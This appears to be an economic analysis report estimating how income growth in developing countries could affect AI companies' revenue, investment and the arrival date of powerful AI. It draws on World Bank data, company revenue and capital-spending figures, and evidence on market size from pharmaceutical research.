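# Does faster growth in poor countries bring powerful AI sooner?

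## How could growth in poor countries affect when powerful AI arrives?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems of a stated level of ability will exist. Forecasters usually express them as probabilities, such as a 50% chance by one year and a 90% chance by a later one. This report concerns powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm, want powerful AI to arrive later so that there is more time to prepare.

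Economic growth in poor countries could affect when powerful AI arrives, though only indirectly. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting technology that richer countries already have, which economists call catch-up growth. People who earn more buy more, save more and use more energy, and some of that money may help the companies that build the most capable AI models. An obvious objection is that people in poor countries spend so little on AI that the effect must be negligible. In 2013, a researcher on AI safety argued that faster economic growth in general might leave too little time for safety work. By 2020, people debating where charitable money should go had applied the same worry to growth in poor countries.

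### What goes into AI progress

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. A company that wants a better model has two broad options. It can use more compute, which is the computing power for training and running AI models, or it can find methods that get a more capable model out of the same compute. Improvement of the second sort is algorithmic progress. The two multiply, and their product is effective compute:

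effective compute = compute × gain from algorithmic progress

If a company triples its compute and doubles the efficiency of its methods, its effective compute grows sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates (measured in logarithms) add. So if compute accounts for half of the growth in effective compute, and an outside event makes compute grow 1% faster, effective compute grows only 0.5% faster.

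Both factors depend on money, electricity and people. The money comes from customers, and from investors who expect more customers later. Much of it goes on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so a company with plenty of cash may still have to wait for a grid connection. Researchers develop the better methods, but they also need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. Extra money therefore contributes to both factors, though perhaps not equally, and it can't speed up some things much, such as building a new chip factory, which takes years however rich the buyer is.

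### From higher incomes to an earlier date

The argument that growth in poor countries speeds up AI has several links, and every one of them can fail or run backwards.

1. Incomes rise, and some of the people and firms who gain become paying customers for AI. This fails if households spend the gain on food and school fees, or use the free version of a chatbot. It reverses if free users take up computing power that the company would otherwise have spent on training.

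2. People with higher incomes save more, and their savings can pass through banks and investment funds into world capital markets, where they make it cheaper for an AI company to raise money. But a country that is growing fast also needs roads, housing and power stations. If it borrows more than it saves, it draws capital away from everyone else.

3. A richer population uses more electricity and buys more phones and machines. Larger orders let the makers of chips and power equipment expand and spread their fixed costs. In the short run, though, the same orders may compete with data centres for the same transformers and gas turbines, which makes AI more expensive to build.

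4. AI companies respond to these changes in sales, capital costs and input prices by investing more in frontier AI, or less. They may hardly respond at all if they are already buying every chip they can get, or if they make their plans around customers in rich countries.

5. The change in investment alters the pace of progress, and the date of powerful AI moves. How far it moves depends on what is holding progress back. If researchers are short of compute, money helps quickly. If they are short of an idea, a bigger budget may help only a little.

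6. An earlier date leaves less time for safety work and a later date leaves more. This matters most for problems that need serial time, where each step depends on the one before and extra staff cannot shorten the wait. Even here there is a complication, since a richer world can pay for more safety researchers, and some of their questions may be hard to study before stronger models exist.

Economists measure links like these with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticities along a single route multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose that a 1% rise in developing countries' incomes raises AI companies' revenue by 0.1%, that 1% more revenue raises their investment by 0.5%, and that 1% more investment raises the pace of progress by 0.5%. Then a 10% rise in incomes speeds up progress by 0.25%. The first link deserves the closest look because,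 if hardly any of the new income reaches AI companies, strong later links cannot make up for much of the loss.

Customers, savings and energy demand are separate ways that growth in poor countries could affect when powerful AI arrives. Growth could have an effect through savings, for example, even if it produced no paying customers. Treating the three as steps that must all happen would therefore make an effect look too unlikely. Their effects add together, and they can partly cancel because some may bring AI sooner and others may delay it.

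Growth can also affect the pace of AI progress directly, bypassing most of the list, if a country trains enough engineers and builds enough industry to make advanced chips and AI models itself. Most poor countries are a long way from that, but China isn't, which is one reason the answer depends so much on how "developing country" is defined.

### Which countries count as developing

Here, "developing countries" means those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. The bank, an international lender to the governments of poorer countries, sorts economies into four groups on 1 July each year by gross national income per person in the previous year. Gross national income is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The bank converts it to dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. The latest classification covers 218 economies, according to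 the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The output figures come from the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2023*, which covers the world, the income groups and China in one release. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year.

| Income group | Income per person in 2025 | GDP in 2023 | Share of world GDP |
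|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | $0.6 trillion | 0.6% |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | $7.4 trillion | 7.0% |
| Upper-middle, without China | $4,636 to $14,375 | $11.6 trillion | 11.0% |
| China (upper-middle) | $14,230 | $17.8 trillion | 16.9% |
| High | more than $14,375 | $67.7 trillion | 64.2% |

The GDP columns use the bank's July 2024 income groups, and the bank has since reclassified a few countries. In July 2026, it moved Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo from low to lower-middle. None of the six reached high income and no country moved down, so the membership of the developing group didn't change that year.

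China came very close to leaving it. Its income of $14,230 per person was $145, or about 1%, short of the line, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High Income Group*, a repost of a note by Our World in Data. China may well cross next time. Its GDP per person rose by 4.3% in dollar terms in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* (2026). But the threshold also rises with inflation, and exchange rates can shift the result either way.

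With China, developing countries produced 35.5% of the world's output in 2023. Without it they produced 18.6%. Newer figures barely change this. Developing countries' GDP was $39.4 trillion in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026), out of the $111.7 trillion in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). That is 35.3%. Taking off the $18.6 trillion that the World Bank's *Gross National Income for China* (2026) gives for the same year leaves 18.6% again. (The subtraction mixes national income with GDP, but for China the two are close enough for this purpose.)

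If China stops being classified as a developing country in July 2027, developing countries' share of world output will drop by almost half, even though nobody's income will have changed. Anyone making a claim about how much developing countries matter to AI therefore needs to state whether it includes China.

These shares use market exchange rates, which are more useful for AI than rates adjusted for local prices. Companies buy advanced chips on the world market with dollars or a currency convertible into dollars, and low rents at home don't make the chips cheaper. Adjusting for local prices would give a better measure of living standards, because rent and haircuts are cheap in poor countries, and would give developing countries a considerably larger share.

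Developing countries had 6.79 billion people in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026). About 1.4 billion of them lived in China, and the rest produce roughly $3,900 per person a year. AI companies could reasonably respond in quite different ways to a market with so many potential users who each have so little money.

### Three sizes of change

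"Growth in poor countries" can mean anything from a larger harvest in one village to the industrialisation of a continent, and much of the disagreement about its effect on AI may come from people picturing different amounts of growth. This section uses three amounts as reference points.

The smallest is a charity programme costing $1 billion, which would be very large for private giving but comes to about 15 cents per person in the developing world. If each dollar spent raised someone's income by a dollar for a year, developing countries' output would rise by one part in 39,000, and the world's by less than one part in 100,000. Good programmes may raise incomes by more than they cost, but even one that raised them by ten times its cost would add only about one part in 4,000 to developing countries' output.

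The middle-sized case is a lasting 10% rise in incomes across all developing countries. At 2024 levels, this is worth about $3.9 trillion a year with China and $2.1 trillion without, or 3.5% and 1.9% of world output. It is close to 4,000 times the size of the charity programme, and no donor could bring it about. But it is modest by historical standards. Developing countries' total GDP grew by 3.5% in dollar terms between 2023 and 2024, and at that pace it would grow by 10% in a little under three years.

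The 10% has to be income that people really earn and can spend. Revised statistics can make an economy look bigger without giving anyone more money to spend on AI. Jordan, for example, moved up an income group in July 2026 largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% bigger than they had thought, as the World Bank explains.

The largest of the three sizes of growth is a large country's rise to the technological frontier, which adds far more output than the other two. India's GDP in 2023 was $3.5 trillion and China's was $17.8 trillion, so an India that grew to China's size would add about $14 trillion, or 13.5% of that year's world output. But the added output probably matters less than the other changes that come with reaching the frontier. A country there trains AI researchers in large numbers, makes advanced equipment, and has companies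 and a government that may want to beat foreign rivals. A country that got a tenth of the way to the frontier might have far less than a tenth of the effect on AI, so it would be a mistake to estimate a malaria programme's effect by dividing China's influence on AI by its income and multiplying by the income the programme adds.

A large country can reach the frontier of AI without high average incomes, because it can gather enough talent and capital in a few cities. China is still middle-income by the World Bank's measure, and its output per hour of work remains well below that of high-income countries. Yet Human Progress reports that it spends a larger share of GDP on research and development than many European countries do, and it is among the world's leaders in AI.

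### Separating size from harm

The effect of growth in poor countries on when powerful AI arrives can be expressed as a number of days earlier or later. Forecasters disagree about the arrival date by years, so even if rising incomes in Kenya did bring powerful AI a few days sooner, nobody would notice. The number has to come from comparing two imagined worlds that differ only in how fast poor countries grew.

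Whether an earlier date is worse is a question of harm, and it has little to do with poor countries. It depends on what people would do with the extra time, and on which other dangers they would face while they waited. The two answers combine by multiplication:

expected harm = days by which the date moves forward × expected harm per day

Somebody who thinks safety researchers urgently need every week they can get may still consider a charity programme harmless, because it moves the arrival of powerful AI by a tiny fraction of a second. Somebody else may accept that the rise of a large country moves the date by months and welcome this, because they expect powerful AI to cure diseases and see no great danger in its coming early. They disagree about how much good or harm each day of earlier arrival does, and better data on AI spending in developing countries would not settle that. A small number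 of days is also not enough by itself to dismiss the worry. If powerful AI could kill or disempower everyone alive, the harm per day might be very large, and multiplying it by a small number of days could give almost any total.

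## How much of the money behind frontier AI comes from developing countries?

People in developing countries make up a large share of AI users but supply very little of the industry's money. Developing countries other than China probably account for about 4% of the leading American model companies' revenue. No company seems to publish this figure, so the estimate combines several partial ones and could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

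Counting users, revenue, capital expenditure or computers gives very different answers. A student in Lagos who uses the free version of a chatbot is a user but brings in no subscription revenue, and her questions may go to a data centre in Virginia that an American company paid for. A data centre in Mumbai that runs chatbots for customers in Singapore adds to India's compute even if nobody in India buys anything. Revenue is the most relevant measure here because it comes closest to showing how much of any new income would reach AI companies.

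### Many users, few of whom pay

Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, which uses data from the tracking firm Sensor Tower. India and Brazil are among the largest markets, alongside the United States, Japan and France. But only about 5% of users, or about 45 million people, pay for a subscription. Some of these subscribers live elsewhere, but the United States and Canada have enough users, about 90 million, to account for all of them. Where users live is therefore a poor guide to where the money comes from.

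India has the widest known gap between use and payment. In 2025 it had roughly 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps (apps that produce text, images or other material on request) but about 1% of the revenue from purchases made inside them. Its revenue per download was about one twenty-fifth of the level elsewhere. This comparison may slightly understate how much Indian users pay, because downloads count new users while revenue also comes from existing ones, which lowers revenue per download in countries where many people have just started. Correcting for this would have to change the figures enormously to close the gap.

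India's share of downloads is close to its share of the world's population, but its share of in-app revenue is well below its share of world output, which was 3.3% in 2023. So Indians are poorer than the average customer and also spend a smaller share of their income on AI apps. Per dollar of GDP, they spend about 30% of the world average. If all other developing countries outside China spent at India's rate, the group, including India, would provide 5.6% of in-app revenue. Brazil and Mexico probably spend at a higher rate because they are richer. Low-income countries such as Ethiopia probably spend at a lower rate, but their combined output is too small to affect the total much.

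Price is part of the explanation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells a plan called ChatGPT Go for about $5 a month in India and other emerging markets. OpenAI's standard plan in rich countries has long cost $20 a month, so four Indian subscribers on Go bring in about as much as one American on the standard plan.

The gap in how much people use the models is much smaller. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* covers the 70-plus countries with the most ChatGPT users. Users in the leading countries used about three times as many reasoning tokens per person as users in the lagging ones. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. The lagging countries need not be the poorest, so this ratio can't be compared directly with the Indian figures. But if a user in a poor country needs a third as much computing as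 a user in a rich one and brings in a twenty-fifth as much revenue, free use could well take resources away from training, at least until some of these users start to pay.

In-app figures exclude subscriptions bought on a company's website, contracts with businesses, fees from programmers who build AI into their own products, and advertising. A software firm in Bengaluru that buys AI tools for 5,000 programmers would normally do so by contract, so the 1% leaves out some of the largest purchases in India. It also leaves out the bigger and more numerous contracts of American banks and software companies. Excluding business sales probably makes developing countries look more important to AI companies than they are.

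Advertising could eventually narrow the gap, because it earns something, though not much, from people who would never subscribe. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, makes an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, according to The Decoder. (The 21 cents is better read as excluding Europe, which Pinterest reports separately and where it earns more.) If ChatGPT earned the same amounts from advertising, and developing countries outside China had 60% of its users, which is a guess, those countries would bring in at most 13% of its advertising revenue. That is well above their likely share of subscriptions but still far below their assumed share of users.

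### Business customers and the American share

Most of the money now comes from businesses, especially large ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Only 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The other 79% came from metered use, where customers pay for the amount of text the models read and write.

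Anthropic's revenue is also very concentrated. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, probably several times the share from all developing countries combined.

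About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a wire item on a Chinese financial news site. The item appeared almost four weeks before Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the public prospectus for its share sale, and it names no countries, so the figure is best treated as approximate. A third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $1.5 billion.

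Most of that $1.5 billion must have come from rich countries. In 2023, the United States produced about $27.7 trillion of output, the other high-income countries about $40 trillion, and developing countries other than China $19.6 trillion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so two-thirds of the output in their foreign markets comes from rich countries such as Germany, Japan and Britain. Even if a dollar of income led to as much AI spending in Nigeria as in Germany, developing countries would supply only a third of Anthropic's foreign revenue. Foreign revenue is a third of the company's total, so their share of the total would be 11%.

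A dollar of income in Nigeria almost certainly leads to less spending on AI than a dollar of income in a rich country. Poor households spend most of their money on necessities, and many firms in poor countries are farms, shops and workshops with little office work for an AI model to do. Slow or expensive internet connections also limit AI use.

Billing addresses also don't always show where AI is used or where the demand for it comes from. 东方财富网 also reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, whose customers may be in a different country from the people who use the product. If a multinational pays in New York for AI that its staff use in Manila, the accounts understate use in the Philippines. An Indian outsourcing firm may pay in Bengaluru for AI that it uses on work for American banks. That money counts as Indian, but it depends on American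 demand, so higher household incomes in India wouldn't increase it much.

There seems to be no public breakdown of OpenAI's revenue by country. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, and more than half came from businesses, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. The foreign share is probably higher than a third, because OpenAI sells more to consumers than Anthropic does and many of those consumers live abroad. The estimate below assumes half.

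### The money that pays for data centres

Revenue from AI models is still small next to the cost of the buildings and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own much of the computing power that frontier AI runs on, reported a combined capital expenditure of about $410 billion for 2025. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies their forecasts, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. The spending for April to June comes from the previous edition of Fitzgerald's tally, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

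| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent in April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $54.8 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $171.8 billion |

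The companies are on course to meet these forecasts. They spent over $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months, by Fitzgerald's count.

Some of the changes in the forecasts are unrelated to how much computing power the companies will get. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion because memory chips became more expensive. Microsoft lowered its own from $190 billion to $175 billion in July, mainly because an accounting change moved about $15 billion of data-centre leases out of capital expenditure without changing its plans, as Platformonomics explains. Including those leases would bring the four-company total to roughly $735 billion to $755 billion. Microsoft's further cut of $5 billion in October reflected a real delay, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

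Not all of the money goes to AI, either. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) describes the spending as "primarily on AI data center equipment", but Amazon also builds warehouses, and about 11% of its capital expenditure from April to June went to things other than its cloud business. Microsoft buys processors that serve both AI and ordinary software. However, the total leaves out other companies that build AI data centres, and some data centres that Meta finances through partners and keeps off its own books.

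In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $28.7 billion, while the four big companies spent almost $305 billion, so model sales to developing countries were a tiny fraction of what the data centres cost. Most of the money came from older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, or from investors. Those businesses have little cash to spare. From April to June, Meta had only $784 million left after its capital expenditure, and Google spent $5.9 billion more than it took in, according to Platformonomics.

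People in developing countries also help pay for AI through advertising, which statistics on AI revenue miss. Someone in São Paulo who clicks on an Instagram advertisement adds to the profits that Meta spends on chips, even if she has never used a chatbot. For now, developing countries may contribute more this way than through AI subscriptions, and they certainly do if China is included. Meta attributed $18.4 billion, or 11% of its revenue, to advertisers in China in its annual report for 2024. Chinese people can't normally use Facebook, but many of these advertisers are exporters looking for customers abroad, so much of the money originally comes from shoppers in America and Europe.

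Adding all these sums together would be a mistake because they overlap. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute in the coming years, according to Rijo. When a customer in Nairobi pays Anthropic $100, much of it soon becomes revenue for a cloud company, and then perhaps for a chip maker. Counting it each time would make the market look two or three times as large as it is without changing Kenya's share.

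### Where the computers are

The location of compute suggests that China is important and other developing countries are negligible. In a dataset of large AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI compiled in early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China about 15%. All other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, shared the remaining 10%, so developing countries outside China could have had only a few per cent. The dataset covers a minority of the world's AI chips and is well over a year old, a long time in this industry, but newer data would have to be very different to change the order.

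American companies have since announced large projects in India. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years for AI and cloud services in the country. Spread evenly, Google's spending comes to about $3 billion a year, or 1.5% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026, and Microsoft's comes to about $4.4 billion a year, or 2.6% of its planned capital expenditure.

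Projects like these will raise India's share of the world's compute faster than its share of the money. The American owners supply the capital, choose what to run there and can sell the output to customers in other countries. They may pick a site for its land, electricity and friendly state government. Conversely, most poor countries rent computing from data centres abroad, so their spending on AI supports compute counted in richer countries' statistics.

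### Low, central and high estimates

A rough estimate of the revenue share depends on two assumptions. The first is how much of each company's revenue comes from outside the United States, which is a third for Anthropic and assumed to be half for OpenAI. The second is how much developing countries spend on AI per dollar of GDP, compared with rich countries other than the United States. The last column of the table weights the two companies by their revenue in the first half of 2026.

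| Spending on AI per dollar of GDP, compared with other rich countries | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth (low) | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| One-quarter (central) | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| The same (high) | 11.0% | 16.4% | 13.3% |

The central case is that developing countries outside China provide about 4% of frontier AI revenue. This estimate is based mostly on India, whose in-app revenue suggests a share of 5.6% for the whole group. The central case is lower because business sales, now the larger part of the market, probably come even more from rich countries. At the pace of early 2026, 4% would be about $2.5 billion a year, or 13 cents for every $1,000 that people in these countries earn.

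The low case would be right if big corporate contracts make up even more of AI companies' revenue than they seem to. A few thousand companies with large programming teams account for most of Anthropic's revenue, and few of them are likely to be in poor countries. The high case assumes that a dollar of income brings AI companies the same revenue wherever someone earns it. The Indian figures make that doubtful, so 13% is closer to a ceiling than to a likely value. But 13% could become realistic if advertising becomes a large source of AI revenue, or if local firms adopt AI as quickly as they adopted mobile phones.

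Including China changes the estimate only if Chinese AI companies count as part of frontier AI, since the American ones sell almost nothing there directly. Chinese companies' share of world revenue from advanced models is probably below the 15% that China had of Epoch AI's computing total. Many of them publish models that anyone can download and run, and they compete by being cheap, as Sacra notes. Taking 3%, 8% and 15% as low, central and high guesses for their share, and treating all of that revenue as Chinese money, gives these totals:

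| Estimate | Developing countries without China | With China and its AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5% |
| Central | 4% | 12% |
| High | 13% | 26% |

The figures with China are much weaker than the others, because they rest on guesses about revenue that Chinese companies mostly don't report separately.

At a 4% share, a 10% rise in incomes across developing countries outside China would add about 0.4% to the American companies' revenue if spending on AI rose in step with income. Spending may rise faster than income. In the central case, people in other rich countries earn roughly ten times as much as people in these developing countries and spend four times as large a share of their income on AI. If a country moved smoothly from one position to the other as it grew, its AI spending would rise by about 1.6% for every 1% rise in income, and the 10% rise would add about 0.7% to revenue.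 But rich countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs, which a modest rise in income wouldn't bring straight away, so the increase in revenue would probably be closer to 0.4%.

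## Would more customers in poor countries lead companies to invest more in frontier AI?

A frontier model costs a lot to develop but very little to copy. Once a company has trained one, it can sell access in Nairobi as easily as in New York, and each extra customer adds only the cost of running the model for them. Anything the customer pays above that helps cover the cost of development, so a company that expects more customers can justify spending more on its next model. Economists call this the market-size effect.

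Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) contains a simple model of the effect. It is about drug companies but fits AI fairly well. Each new drug for an illness takes the market from the previous one, and its owner earns a profit of π a year until a better drug comes along. If companies invent n new drugs a year and the interest rate is r, owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). Each dollar of research produces δ new drugs a year on average. Companies add research until the last dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when

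n = δπ − r

The model assumes that people spend a fixed share of their income on drugs, so π rises in proportion to customers' income. If the interest rate is low, a 1% rise in income brings roughly 1% more new drugs.

### Evidence from medicines

It is hard to test this by comparing sales with inventions, because a good drug creates its own sales. Acemoglu and Linn instead estimated how the potential market for each category of drug changed as the American baby-boom generation aged between 1970 and 2000, holding each age group's drug use fixed. This avoids the problem because new drugs didn't cause the baby boom. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. The rise was 4% to 6% for drugs with a new active ingredient, although there were only 442 of those.

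In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a far smaller response. They used drug companies' revenue in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, including Brazil, China, Mexico and Turkey. Because new drugs also raise revenue, they used population, GDP and deaths from the relevant diseases to isolate changes in revenue that the new drugs had not caused. A 1% increase in revenue led to about 0.23% more drugs with new active ingredients. This is an average of separate estimates for each class of drug, and a single estimate for all classes was only 0.10%. On average, it took about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over a drug's lifetime to bring one more drug to market.

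Most of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from how the researchers defined market size. Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, meaning what sales would be if only the number and incomes of people in each age group changed. They found that a 1% rise in the potential market went with about 4% more drugs and, in other data, about 4% more actual sales. Dividing the rise in drugs by the rise in sales gives about 1% more drugs for 1% more sales, as their model predicts. Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity of 4 would mean drugs get cheaper to invent as companies invent more of them, which they find implausible. That objection is good if drugs rise 4% for each 1% rise in actual sales, but much weaker if they rise only 1%.

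Dubois and colleagues suggest that the remaining fourfold gap may arise because profit margins are higher in the United States, which supplied the data for many earlier studies, and because the easiest drugs to find are running out. Competition could also contribute. In their simplest model, each new drug pushes prices down, so the number of drugs grows only with the square root of the number of potential patients.

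For AI, the difference between research spending and what the research produces matters. If competition removes any excess profit, companies spend all the extra revenue left after production costs on research, even when it buys few extra drugs. If revenue rises by 10% and the number of new drugs by 2.3%, research spending may still rise by 10%, with each new drug costing about 7.5% more. The elasticity of investment could therefore be close to 1 while the elasticity of invention is 0.23. More direct evidence suggests that the elasticity of investment is somewhat lower. Giaccotto and colleagues (2005), whom Dubois and colleagues cite, estimated that a 1% rise in drug prices increases research spending by 0.58%.

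A range of 0.6 to 1 seems reasonable for AI investment, but even 0.6 could be too high. The drug studies mostly compare categories of drugs, and a drug company can move chemists from allergies to heart disease. The AI industry can't move chips from one frontier to another, so it has to find more of them in total. A larger market also may not lead to much more basic research. Medicare Part D, an American programme that subsidises medicines for older people, enlarged the market for the drugs they use. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) found a strong response in early clinical trials, but Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect on biomedical research in the following decade in *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*. More customers may likewise lead AI companies to buy more compute without producing many new ideas.

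In one way, the effect could be stronger for AI than for medicines. Drug companies do little research on malaria because most people who catch it can't pay much, and sales of heart drugs in rich countries don't change that. With AI, customers in Kenya and Canada can pay for the same model, so even a small payment from Kenya helps fund frontier AI. But companies may serve poor countries with small, cheap models and direct some of the extra research towards making those cheaper, which would weaken the effect.

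### How AI use rises with income

The best data on use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The September 2025 edition found that countries with 1% higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. According to the full report, Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Anthropic (2026) found the same 0.7% figure in a million conversations from November 2025. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person uses Claude about five times as much per person, so poor countries use it more per dollar of income than rich ones.

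The relationship may vary between countries. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, split the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into three equal groups by income. The elasticity was 0.76 in the poorest group, which includes India and Indonesia, 0.44 in the middle group and 0.63 in the richest. The data don't cover China. Allowing for these differences between groups widens the plausible range for the worldwide elasticity from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74. The middle group's low elasticity matters less here because that group extends up to Poland, a high-income country.

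It is unclear whether poor countries are catching up in AI use. The 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in November, according to Anthropic's March 2026 edition. ChatGPT use seems to be becoming less concentrated. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania as catching up with the early adopters in messages per person. But the countries that climbed the ranking most were Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, which are all much richer than Nigeria. Both trends could be real, since Claude attracts more programmers and ChatGPT has a much broader range of users.

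None of this proves that extra income causes extra AI use. Anthropic warns that income may be a proxy for something else, such as education. If so, a cash transfer that didn't improve schools or internet connections would raise AI use by less than 0.7% for each 1% it added to income.

### Why use is a poor guide to spending

Anthropic's country figures count conversations on both free and paid plans, so a student's homework question counts as much as a paying engineer's long session building an app. Coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because coursework suits the free plan better than complex work such as software engineering does.

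Conversations also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. In Anthropic's June 2026 edition, which ranks work conversations by the wages of the jobs that normally involve such tasks, those in the top third used about twice as many tokens as those in the bottom third. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and they would pay more for conversations that use more tokens.

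Users and revenue can diverge widely, even within one rich country. The research firm Emarketer expects 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the first half of the year.

India allows a rough comparison of the two elasticities. It has about 18% of the world's people and 3.3% of its output, so its income per person is just under a fifth of the world average. Its use of Claude is 0.27 times the average. Its roughly 1% share of the world's in-app revenue implies that its in-app spending on AI per person is only about 0.06 times the average. If income explained both gaps, the income elasticity would be about 0.8 for use and 1.7 for spending.

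But income probably doesn't explain all of the spending gap. Apps of all kinds earn about $0.03 per download in India and more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to TechRepublic's *India's App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* (2026). That is roughly a sevenfold difference, but Southeast Asia is only about twice as rich as India, and Latin America about four times. Indians may be unusually reluctant to pay for apps, or spending may rise sharply once a country reaches a certain income. In the first case, an elasticity of 1.7 is too high for other poor countries. In the second, it is too low for countries near that income. An elasticity of 1.5 is a reasonable working figure, though the true value could easily be 1 or 2.

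### From income to revenue

The effect of growth on AI companies' revenue is then a simple product:

change in AI revenue (%) = developing countries' share × income elasticity of AI spending × change in income (%)

Suppose developing countries outside China supply 5% of frontier AI revenue, slightly above the central estimate of 4%. If the income elasticity of AI spending is 1.5 and incomes there rise by 10%, their AI spending rises by about 15%, and total revenue rises by 0.05 × 1.5 × 10% = 0.75%. The dollar figures below assume total revenue of $57 billion a year, the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of 2026.

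| Developing countries' share of revenue | Rise in total revenue | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (low) | 0.3% | $170 million |
| 5% (worked example) | 0.75% | $430 million |
| 13% (high) | 1.95% | $1.1 billion |

If we include China and its AI companies, and Chinese incomes also rise by 10%, the central share of 12% gives 1.8% and the high share of 26% gives 3.9%.

The range in the table is probably too wide, because the share and the elasticity are linked. The 13% share is based on the assumption that people in poor countries already spend as much of each dollar on AI as people in other rich countries do. If so, growth shouldn't raise the fraction of income they spend on AI, and the elasticity should be about 1, which lowers the high result to 1.3%. The 2% share is based on the assumption that they spend a tenth as much of each dollar, which fits an elasticity of about 2 and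 raises the low result to 0.4%. The answer for a 10% rise in incomes is therefore more likely to be between 0.4% and 1.3%, with 0.75% as a fair middle value.

The AI industry can gain or lose $430 million in annual revenue quickly. Anthropic had about 500 business customers spending over $1 million a year in February 2026 and more than 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Around 430 new customers spending $1 million a year each would add as much revenue as a 10% rise in the incomes of more than five billion people.

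A $1 billion charity programme would have a tiny effect through this channel. If it raised incomes outside China by $1 billion for a year, the same formula gives about $200,000 of extra AI revenue, which is too high if the money goes to very poor households. By contrast, if India's economy grew to the size of China's, its AI spending would multiply by about 11. If India now supplies 1% of AI revenue, that growth alone would raise total AI revenue by about a tenth.

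If investment rises by 0.6% to 1% for each 1% rise in revenue, a 0.75% rise in revenue would raise investment in frontier AI by about 0.45% to 0.75%. The drug figure of 0.23 already accounts for each extra dollar of investment producing less progress, so using it here and then reducing the result for the same reason would count that effect twice.

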